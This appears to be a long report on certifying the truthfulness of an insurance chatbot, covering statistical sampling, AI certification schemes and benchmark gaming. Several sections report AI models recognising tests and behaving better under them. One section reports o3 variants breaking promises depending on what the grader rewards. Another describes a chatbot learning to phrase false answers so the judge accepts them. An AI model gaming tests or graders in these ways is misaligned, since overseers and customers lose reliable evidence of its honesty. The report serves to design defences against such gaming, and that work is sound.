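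The answer key can become outdated while the judge and the chatbot stay the same. If the insurer updates the benefits summary but nobody updates the key, the judge will mark "nine sessions" false, and the chatbot will seem to get worse when it starts giving the correct answer. The check standard won't reveal this, because its stored marks are based on the same old key. Somebody has to compare the key with the current policy, starting with the questions whose marks have changed.

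After an alarm, the certifier can go through the possible causes, starting with the easiest to check. It would look at the judge's chart first, then have a specialist check the 16 or more answers marked false against the current policy. If most of them really are false, it would compare the mix of questions with the original one, since a larger share of hard questions raises the rate of false answers even if the chatbot hasn't changed. It could then give the live chatbot the questions from the original test. A worse result on questions whose right answers haven't changed would point to the model, the prompt, the documents or the servers.

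### Suspending and withdrawing the certificate

An alarm alone is too weak a reason to suspend a certificate, because a scheme with 100 chatbots whose false-answer rates all stayed at 1.5% would still get about 22 false alarms a year. The certifier should first confirm the problem with a larger sample, such as 2,000 fresh answers. If more than 40 false answers counted as confirmation, a chatbot still at 1.5% would fail only 3% of the time, and a chatbot at 3% would pass less than 1% of the time.

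If the larger sample confirms the problem, the certification body has several options under ISO/IEC 17065. It can let the certificate continue under conditions, such as more frequent sampling. It can reduce the scope, perhaps by removing questions about exclusions, which the insurer would then pass to its helpline. It can also suspend the certificate until the insurer has fixed the fault, or withdraw it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems, a suspension should last no more than six months in most cases.

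Fixing a chatbot can take much less than six months. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, and an insurer might be able to act as quickly if it keeps its last certified version ready and the AI developer still offers that model. The scheme could allow two working days for this before suspending the certificate. The insurer would have to pass a new test to end the suspension. The scheme would withdraw certificates from insurers that can't get back under the limit, or that changed the language model and hid the change from the certifier.

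None of this helps customers who have already acted on a false answer. A manufacturer can recall faulty kettles only if it can reach the people who bought them, but the insurer has a record of every conversation. The scheme could require the insurer to search those records for other cases of the same mistake and write to the customers affected, especially any who may have gone without treatment.

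### The cost of continuous sampling

Weekly samples of 500 add up to 26,000 answers a year. Marking them is the main expense, because customers' questions have no answer key. A specialist who spent five minutes on each answer would need almost 42 hours a week. If an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% marked them first, it would flag about nine answers in a normal week. The specialist could check those and a random 50 of the others in about five hours.

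A rise in falsehoods is harder to detect at small insurers. If a chatbot gives only 500 factual answers a month, the certifier will need 2.3 months on average to notice that the falsehood rate has doubled, even if it marks every answer. Such an insurer would have to rely more on paired tests before each update and on extra test questions put to the live service.

Real conversations make the best samples, partly because a chatbot can't detect which ones will be checked later. But they may also mention illnesses, pregnancies and debts. When Anthropic investigated bugs in 2025, its privacy rules limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported, according to the account that Willison quotes. The rules protected users but also kept engineers from examining the replies they needed to find the bugs.

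Asking for consent would protect privacy but could bias the sample. Customers with embarrassing or frightening questions seem the most likely to refuse, and some of those questions will be about exclusions, where the chatbot makes most of its mistakes. Removing names does not fully protect privacy, since a rare diagnosis and a postcode together may identify somebody.

One compromise is to keep the conversations on the insurer's computers and run the judge there. The certifier would choose conversations at random from a complete numbered list and receive only the marks, plus redacted copies of the few answers its specialists need to see. The insurer would then control both the conversations and the judge, so the certifier would also need to inspect the system without notice and add some conversations of its own with known correct marks.

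## How test suites are gamed, and the defences against it

A certifier that leaves the judge running on the insurer's computers has to guard against tampering. But there are easier ways than tampering to inflate a chatbot's result, and some don't require cheating.

The AI developer may have trained the chatbot's language model on the laboratory's questions, perhaps without noticing. The insurer may have submitted many versions and advertised only the best result, or given the laboratory a version that no customer will use. The chatbot may also answer more carefully whenever a conversation looks like a test. People often call all of these "gaming the benchmark", but a defence against one can be useless against another. Keeping the questions secret, for instance, does not stop the insurer from submitting a specially prepared version.

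### Test questions in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions get into a model's training data. The text that developers collect from the internet may include the files of a public test, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Collections of practice questions may contain near copies. Some developers also include test questions on purpose. Researchers call all of this contamination, whether or not it is deliberate.

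Deliberately adding test material to a model's training data is an effective way to raise its scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six tests. The model averaged 53% on those tests, compared with 42% when trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead. On two of the tests, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million examples.

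Public models seem to gain less. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which some models did up to 8% worse on newly written school mathematics problems than on the well-known GSM8K set. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' answers to original and reworded test questions. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored an average of 19 percentage points higher on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models, mostly older ones, by each set of answers. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places.

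Contamination that raises every score equally does little harm to leaderboards, because they only compare models. But a certificate has a fixed limit, so contamination can let a chatbot pass when it should fail. Suppose a chatbot's true falsehood rate is 3%, but it has memorised 1,200 of the laboratory's 2,000 questions. It will give about 24 false answers to the other 800 and none to the memorised ones. Its measured rate will be 1.2%, so it will pass even with the guard band.

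Rewording the questions is an easy way to check for memorisation, because the answer key stays the same. If the chatbot had memorised only the wording, the reworded test would produce about 60 false answers instead of 24. But rewording can also make questions harder. On one test, models that had never seen the questions scored about 21 points lower on the new wording, so the laboratory would need to try both versions on a chatbot known not to have seen the questions. The comparison also fails if the developer has trained on reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng's check missed all eight models trained that way, though comparing reworded questions with entirely new ones did detect the training.

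*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes deleting or scrambling some of the information in a question. A model that still answers correctly without a fact it needs has probably seen the question before. The paper reports suspicious gains in many models, but to very different degrees.

Neither check deals with a chatbot that has learned the fact itself. If it learned from a leaked question that the policy covers nine physiotherapy sessions, it will say "nine" however the customer asks. That is the truthful answer the insurer and the customer want, but it is no longer evidence of how the chatbot handles the clauses that didn't leak. The laboratory has to test those with new questions.

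### Keeping questions secret

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends partly on the test's age and how widely its questions have circulated. A laboratory can keep its questions secret only until it uses them to test a chatbot. The chatbot runs on computers belonging to the insurer, the AI developer or a cloud company, and any of them may keep a copy of every question. The laboratory therefore needs a supply of new questions.

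Writing test questions is expensive. If a specialist takes 15 minutes to write a question and establish the answer, 2,000 questions take 500 hours. General questions, such as what a deductible is, can be used to test several insurers' systems, but the answers to most questions depend on the policy.

The laboratory could save money by replacing only half the questions each time, which would also help it detect leaks. If the chatbot gives 10 false answers to 1,000 old questions and 25 to 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The certificate should then be based only on the new questions.

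In a paired test of an update, the laboratory gives the old and new versions the same questions. If it tests the old version in January and the new one in June, the developer has had five months to train on those questions. It is safer to test both versions on the same day with a new set, if the old version is still available.

### The best of 27 attempts

On the voting website Chatbot Arena, some companies could test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. To check whether this practice could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

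Arena's *Our response* objects that the difference between the two scores is only noise because their margins of error overlap. The difference is noise, but a company that can publish whichever copy scored higher can use that noise to raise its published score.

The same thing can happen with the insurance chatbot. Suppose an insurer has 27 versions, all with a true falsehood rate of 2.3%, and each takes its own test of 2,000 independent questions. The standard error of each result is 0.335 percentage points. The best of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations better than the mean, so the best result will be near

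2.3% − 2.0 × 0.335% = 1.6%.

The insurer could truthfully advertise this result, although every one of its versions is over the limit. The chance of a false pass rises under either decision rule:

| Decision rule | Chance that one version passes | Chance that at least one of 27 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (at most 40 false) | 21% | Over 99% |
| Guard band (at most 29 false) | 0.5% | 12% |

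The guard band helps a great deal, but its designers assumed a single attempt. The effect of repeated attempts is smaller if all 27 versions answer the same questions, because a lucky set of questions then helps them all.

One remedy is to make the pass mark stricter with every attempt. Under the Bonferroni correction, 27 attempts would cut the number of false answers allowed from 29 to 22. But a good chatbot, one that answers falsely 1% of the time, would then pass any one test about 72% of the time instead of 98%.

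A better remedy is to let the insurer choose its favourite version, then test that version once more on new questions and count only the new result. Any luck in the earlier tests wouldn't carry over, so the version's expected result would return to 2.3% and its chance of passing the guarded test to 0.5%. This also addresses Arena's argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, because the insurer could use as many tests as it liked to choose a version, as long as it didn't use them for the certificate.

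Arena has moved some way towards this. It said that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By its own analysis, picking the best of 50 tests adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as people keep voting. Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but their simulated figures are inconsistent (about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, about 50 for 20 in another), and Arena points out that they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Willison argues that publishing only the winner's score gives companies a reason to enter dozens of models, which is true whichever estimate is right.

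Even with a confirmation test, an insurer that failed could start again. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 2% has a 4% chance of passing the guarded test, so an insurer that tried every month would have a 39% chance of getting a certificate within a year. The scheme therefore needs a record of every attempt. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish all scores permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

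Such a record works only if every laboratory reports to it, since an insurer could otherwise use a different laboratory for each attempt. The record can't include tests that the insurer runs privately, but these do little harm if the official questions are new. Publishing every failure might discourage insurers from applying. Printing the number of attempts on the certificate, without the scores, would probably give readers most of what they need.

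### A version made for the laboratory

Singh and colleagues also warn that there was no guarantee the model on Arena's leaderboard was the one the company offered to the public. A kettle manufacturer could similarly send the laboratory a kettle with more insulation than the ones it sells. Certifiers prevent this by buying the kettles they test from shops.

To test an insurance chatbot anonymously, testers have to be customers. If the insurer set up their accounts, it would know which ones belonged to testers and could give them better answers. Buying 20 policies at $500 a month would cost the certification scheme $120,000 a year. For a test of 2,000 questions, each tester would also have to ask 100, and the insurer might notice because few customers ask that many.

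A small comparison using the anonymous accounts would be more practical. The testers might ask 200 of the laboratory's questions and check whether the answers agree in substance with those the laboratory received. This would reveal whether the laboratory had been given a much better model than the one behind the anonymous accounts, but it would miss a small difference. The insurer's contract with the certifier would also have to allow it, since testers would be asking about illnesses they don't have.

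### How Volkswagen passed

Buying a product anonymously doesn't help if the product can detect that it is being tested. For years, regulators in the United States and Europe measured new cars' emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car followed a published pattern of speeds, which in one American test covers 11 miles in 31 minutes. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that independent laboratories can carry out a standardised, public test transparently and fairly. But manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

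In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emission limits, and concluded that they couldn't meet the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) with an engine that enough customers would want. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they used software that recognised the emissions test by its published speed patterns. The software kept emissions within the limit during a test but cut back the emission controls on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognising tests by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel. They sent this change to cars already on the road, and the company told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

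The discrepancy came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on California roads with portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* notes that two of the cars were also tested on a dynamometer. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The project received about $69,000 in funding, according to the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019).

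Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators false technical explanations. The company eventually agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion. Contag and colleagues point out that regulators rely on heavy fines because a test that measures only the exhaust can rarely reveal such software. The researchers searched the engine software itself and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term, in 406 of 926 versions. Nobody can search a language model's weights for a hidden rule in the same way.

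### Whether on-road tests worked

Volkswagen's fraud was extreme, but other diesel cars also did much better in the laboratory than on the road. ICCT (2017) found that certified light diesel vehicles in major markets emitted on average 2.3 times the NOx limit in real driving. In a later report on European diesels made before on-road testing was introduced, ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT set the threshold itself, and a high reading doesn't prove that a car has a defeat device.

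The European Union added an on-road test. According to ICCT (2016), new diesel models had to take it for monitoring purposes from January 2016, and limits on the results came later. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and this allowance was to fall to 1.5 times by 2020. The allowance is a guard band in the manufacturer's favour. In the United States, the settlement required Volkswagen to test cars in use with the same kind of portable equipment used to catch it.

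The European reform seems to have worked. According to the Swedish research institute IVL, diesel cars' NOx emissions on the road had hardly changed through five generations of ever stricter limits. TU Dresden (2025), using roadside measurements of passing cars from 2013 to 2023, concludes that on-road testing brought diesel emissions into line with the requirements. Diesel cars approved under the new test emitted 86% less NOx on the road than those approved just before it. The fines and the publicity probably helped. Still, a realistic test with a lenient limit achieved far more than stricter limits on an unrealistic test. For a truthfulness scheme, whether the test resembles a customer's conversation probably matters more than whether the limit is 2% or 1.5%.

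The equivalent of a road test is to grade the answers that customers receive. A modest gap between results in the laboratory and in use is much harder to detect than Volkswagen's, because emissions of 15 times the standard are obvious from a single car. If a chatbot gives 1.4% false answers in the laboratory and 2.0% in use, the laboratory needs more than 7,000 answers from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

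### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many examples of both.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did best among that company's models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

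Some studies measure whether a model recognises a test without asking it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. *SayDo* (2026), a November test of models that control robots, examined the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. That reasoning expressed suspicion of a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer episodes. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained none, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

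It is less clear that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This could mean that suspicion made it more careful, or that the most obviously dangerous tasks also looked most like tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model being assessed appeared to recognise the evaluation.

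None of these studies measured false answers about insurance, and a chatbot has no obvious reason to lie about physiotherapy only to real customers. But it might check its documents more carefully, or decline to answer more often, when a question looks like a test. Suppose 2.2% of its answers to customers are false, it recognises 26% of the laboratory's questions as test questions, and its error rate on those is half as high. The laboratory will measure 1.9%, and the chatbot will pass under simple acceptance.

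Questions drawn from real use are the best available defence, because they contain fewer signs of a test. Replaying old conversations may not be enough, because a conversation that includes another chatbot's answers does not quite reproduce real use. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written its replies, even after they replaced the last few messages with new ones.

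Marking live answers avoids this, but a chatbot that hasn't launched has no live answers. The certificate could therefore remain provisional until specialists had checked a few thousand answers to customers. This would expose the first customers to some risk, so the laboratory would still have to test the chatbot before launch.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also do well on tests for the wrong reason even if it does not distinguish them from real use. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to learn to do the task well, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

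In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents that said OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

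| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on the grader's apparent preferences. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. As training went on, the models in a larger set of programming tests increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The results still show that good behaviour under a grader can be poor evidence of how a model will behave without one.

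There is a risk that the insurance chatbot's developer might train it against the laboratory's judge, or one very like it. Suppose the chatbot starts with 60 false answers in 2,000, of which the judge catches 54 and misses 6. After training, the judge catches only 9. If it still misses 6, the total has fallen to 15, or 0.75%. But if the chatbot has learned to phrase its mistakes in ways that the judge accepts, the judge might now miss 36, for a total of 45, or 2.25%. A laboratory that assumes the judge still catches 90% of falsehoods will estimate a rate of 0.5% in both cases.

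The specialists' random sample of answers marked true would distinguish the two cases. With 36 missed falsehoods, a sample of 300 would contain about five on average and would almost always contain at least one. The laboratory could also change judges without telling the developer, but a new judge may share the old one's weaknesses.

### Open methods and secret questions

Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to game, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find the laboratory's mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the key. An insurer that fails the test will want to see the answers that counted against it, and a fair appeal requires the laboratory to show them.

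The scheme could publish its definition of a false answer, the sampling plan, the pass mark and the judge's measured error rates before any test. The laboratory would keep the questions secret until it had used them for the last time, then publish them with their answers, after removing anything that could identify a customer. Anyone could check the old questions for mistakes, and a pattern of mistakes would be a reason to review certificates that depended on those questions.

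The chatbot's developer would learn from the published method what kinds of question to expect, but not which of the many thousands of possible questions the laboratory would draw. Volkswagen, by contrast, needed only the published speed patterns to game the emissions test, because every car drove the same ones. A sampling plan is therefore much safer to publish than a fixed list, provided the laboratory draws new questions.

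### Whether training for the test is a bad thing

According to a common summary of the economist Charles Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An optimist could reply that if the test is good enough, developers can only train a chatbot to pass it by making the chatbot more truthful.

Diesel cars support the optimistic view that a better test can bring real improvement even when manufacturers design for the test. They first designed cars to pass a laboratory test and later to pass a road test, which led to cleaner air. Engineers' motives hardly changed, but the easiest way to pass was now to cut pollution on the road, as regulators wanted.

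Singh and colleagues found more mixed results when they trained models on increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks improved little. Arena objects that the gain is weak evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge. Such a narrow improvement would be misleading for a general assistant. It is less of a problem for an insurance chatbot tested on its own customers' questions, since those are the ones it needs to answer well.

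The optimist's argument is open to the credibility objection because training for the test can also teach a chatbot the judge's mistakes. A developer helps customers when it trains its chatbot on practice questions about the policy. But the scheme's contract should forbid training against the laboratory's own judge, though the laboratory would usually need the specialists' sample to notice a breach.

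## What existing AI certificates and marks tell a buyer

An insurer can already buy certificates and marks for its AI. None of the schemes described here has an announced limit on false answers like the chatbot's 2%, but a customer who sees a mark beside a chatbot may well assume someone has checked its answers. Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026), a German newspaper report on a planned certificate, opens with the question of whether an AI's answers are right and says the new programme will soon help with such questions.

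### What a certificate can attest

AI certificates can cover how a company manages its AI, how it developed a particular system, what it has documented about the system's risks, or how the system behaves in a test. The chatbot's mistake about physiotherapy, caused by an outdated benefits summary, is a good example for comparing them.

| What the certificate covers | What an auditor would examine | Would the auditor notice the mistake? |
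|---|---|---|
| Management system | Whether the insurer has a procedure for updating documents and follows it | Only if the auditor happened to pick this update from the records |
| Development process | How the insurer chose its documents and tested the chatbot before launch | No, if the summary went out of date after launch |
| Documents about risk | Whether the insurer listed outdated documents as a risk and described a safeguard | Only if the auditor tried the safeguard |
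| Measured behaviour | The chatbot's answers to a sample of questions | Yes, if the sample included this question and the answer key came from the policy |

A certificate for good management still has some value, because a test only covers the chatbot as it was on the day, and an insurer that reliably updates its documents will probably make fewer such mistakes next year. But a customer can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot is wrong now.

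ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, control how it uses the AI, and review and improve its own performance. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici point out in *CEDAR-42001* (2026) that an audit against the standard doesn't validate the safety or security of the AI systems themselves. They turned the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions and tried them on an invented company with a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The company conformed in 89.9% of the audit's entries, but only 34.3% of those conforming entries reached their "High-assurance" category. Under other reasonable definitions of the category, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

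The researchers made up the company and its evidence, so these figures don't measure how real certificate holders perform. They do illustrate how a verdict of "conforms" can cover both a procedure that staff follow and monitor closely and one that barely meets the requirement. The standard also sets no limit on errors. An insurer could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot got 5% of its answers wrong, if the insurer managed the problem as the standard requires.

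### Tests and marks from the British Standards Institution

The British Standards Institution's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* comes closer to what the insurer's customers want to know. It is for companies that, like the insurer, have adapted a language model to their own use. Testers compare the model's performance with "defined, measurable criteria" in realistic use cases, to provide evidence that its outputs are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. The criteria could presumably include a falsehood rate, but the institution's description gives no limit for one, so a buyer would have to ask each company which criteria its model had met. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) lists language-model performance among three areas the institution's new schemes covered in October 2026.

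The institution also awards an AI Performance Mark of Trust. According to its announcement *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026), the assessors verify that a company has accurately reported its system's robustness, bias, classification performance and semantic segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions). A system can perform as reported and still perform badly. If an insurer correctly reported that 5% of its chatbot's answers were false, an assessor could confirm the figure even though the chatbot was far over the limit. The announcement, however, presents the mark as a reason to "trust the safety and security" of the company's products.

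### The German and Austrian programmes

TÜV is a name that several separate testing companies share, and they plan to start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certificates:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage covers the risks of a particular use. Auditors study documents and visit the supplier to see how it limits those risks.
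- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a press release from the companies' association, explains that companies can choose any of the three certificates separately, although people often describe them as levels. A customer who sees "TÜV" on the insurer's website would therefore need to know which certificate the insurer had chosen. Even AI Assurance might not cover false answers, because a chatbot can handle garbled questions well and still be wrong about physiotherapy. This could change, since the final criteria will draw on experience from the pilot phase. The pilot partners are a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege (*Pflege* means care), and advice about care raises many of the same problems as advice about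 health insurance.

Some TÜV companies already have AI marks. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. Its first requirements cover whether the product is an AI system and whether the law prohibits what it does. TÜV SÜD's mark for low-risk AI covers products such as factory robots. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety among the things tested. These tests may all be good, but the shared TÜV name makes the marks look more alike than they are.

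TÜV Austria's Trusted AI is the most promising model for a truthfulness certificate, because it includes a statistical test on a defined population of cases. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* page lists 56 audit categories, of which 12 concern the AI's functional requirements and the rest cover software security, ethics and data protection. The certification currently covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers to solve a clearly defined problem. A chatbot built on a general language model probably couldn't be certified yet. In 2026, TÜV-Verband announced a future certification programme. Ten days later, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from TRUSTIFAI, the joint venture behind the Trusted AI method, said that companies needn't wait for such programmes.

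Germany's MISSION KI project published a voluntary standard in November 2025 for AI below the high-risk threshold, which would suit the insurance chatbot. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes six quality dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability, and an assessment procedure companies can carry out themselves. The final report shows how far the system meets the requirements, not just whether it passes. However, if the insurer does the assessment and signs the result itself, the result is only a declaration.

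Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British Standards Institution, is working on an AI audit framework called A5. usd's *A5* (2026), a security consultancy's summary, reports that the office published a draft in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August. The first criteria form a baseline for every kind of AI and every use, so they are unlikely to set a limit on wrong answers about insurance. The method follows C5, the office's existing scheme for cloud services, in which an auditor writes a detailed report on a company's controls that a purchasing department can use but few patients would read.

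| Scheme | Does it cover false answers? | Stated duration | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No limit on errors | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Available to certification bodies |
| British Standards Institution's language-model assessment | Covers accuracy, with no published limit | None | None stated for this service |
| British Standards Institution's performance mark | Not among the measures named | None | None stated |
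| Joint TÜV programme | Not among the tests named | None yet | None stated yet |
| Trusted AI | Possible in principle, but the chatbot is probably out of scope | Three years, with yearly audits | Not accredited in 2025 |
| MISSION KI | Only as part of general reliability | None | None needed for a self-assessment |
| A5 (draft) | No specific limit in a general baseline | Not settled | An auditor's report instead of an accredited certificate |

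ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has the strongest accreditation, even though it is the least connected to the chatbot's answers. An insurer could truthfully advertise an "accredited AI certificate", and most customers would think an accredited laboratory had tested the chatbot.

### What the AI Act requires

For high-risk AI systems, European law goes further than these voluntary schemes. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.

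The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate or which metric to use, so a provider could get a lower figure by counting claims instead of answers. Technical standards are meant to narrow this choice. When Schweighofer and colleagues wrote in September 2025, the standards were unfinished and no detailed conformity assessment scheme existed. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers will assess their own systems. The declared accuracy appears in instructions that go to the business using the system, so that business's customers may never see it.

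The Act classifies AI systems that assess risks and set prices for people's health insurance as high-risk. The insurance chatbot probably isn't high-risk, and the main requirement for it would be that customers are told they are talking to a machine. The insurer would therefore have to obtain a declared accuracy for the system that sets a patient's premium, but not for the chatbot that tells the patient whether an operation is covered.

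Even the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

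### When untrustworthy suppliers buy the seal

A mark can mislead customers even if every certificate is technically correct. To learn anything from a seal, a customer needs trustworthy suppliers to be more likely to have one than untrustworthy suppliers:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived this condition from Bayes' rule and tested it on TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with a new email address for each form and installed the programs on offer, looking for spam and spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, his summary of the work, reports that among more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy,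 compared with 2.5% of the rest.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If the check is easy to pass, sites with something to hide will be especially keen to buy a seal, because they gain a lot from it. Datamation reported a long-standing complaint that companies paid up to $7,000 a year for a seal that showed they had a privacy policy, though not necessarily a good one. TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

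TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that it had made every site change something before certifying it. This is compatible with Edelman's figures, because TRUSTe and Edelman were measuring different things. TRUSTe checked sites against its privacy rules, and Edelman acknowledged that a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. But he thought users saw the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, the seal misled them about practices that Edelman tested for but TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit.

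Some of the gap could also come from differences in the kinds of site that carry seals. A site that asks visitors to register has more use for a privacy seal, and more opportunity to send spam, than one that only publishes content. Edelman found that the difference remained among complex commercial sites, so site type is less likely to explain all of it. Sites with a competing seal that had somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did seem to be slightly more trustworthy.

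Suppose 100 insurers have chatbots, 80 with an actual falsehood rate of 1.5% and 20 with a rate of 2.5%. All 20 insurers with the worse chatbots apply for a mark, because they most need the reassurance, but only 40 of the other 80 do. One scheme reviews documents and, like TRUSTe, rejects 12% of applicants, regardless of their chatbots' quality. Another uses the guarded test of 2,000 answers, which chatbots with a 1.5% rate pass 48% of the time and those with a 2.5% rate pass 0.1% of the time.

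| Scheme | Marked chatbots over the limit | Unmarked chatbots over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads documents | 33% | 5% |
| Tests answers | 0.1% | 25% |

Under the first scheme, customers would do better to trust the chatbots without a mark. The second scheme has the same eager applicants, but its test keeps out almost all the bad chatbots.

Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and others never learn, so users can go on trusting a worthless seal, and companies can go on paying for it, for years because of the reputation of the first companies that displayed it. A truthfulness mark might also start well because its first holders are a few careful insurers, and its owner should not take their good results as proof that the check is strict.

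### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use little energy. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that it had tried to get the label for products that didn't exist. Its investigators set up four fake companies with websites, according to ABC News, and submitted 20 products. GAO obtained certification for 15, was rejected for two and got no answer on three. The 15 included a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air purifier" made from a space heater with a feather duster glued on top.

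Energy Star didn't verify the energy savings that manufacturers reported. Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent third party, according to a passage from GAO's report quoted by the lighting blog LightNOW (2010). Yet other people relied on the label. Real businesses asked to buy products from two of the fake companies, and GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) notes that about $300 million of federal money was going into state rebates for energy-efficient products.

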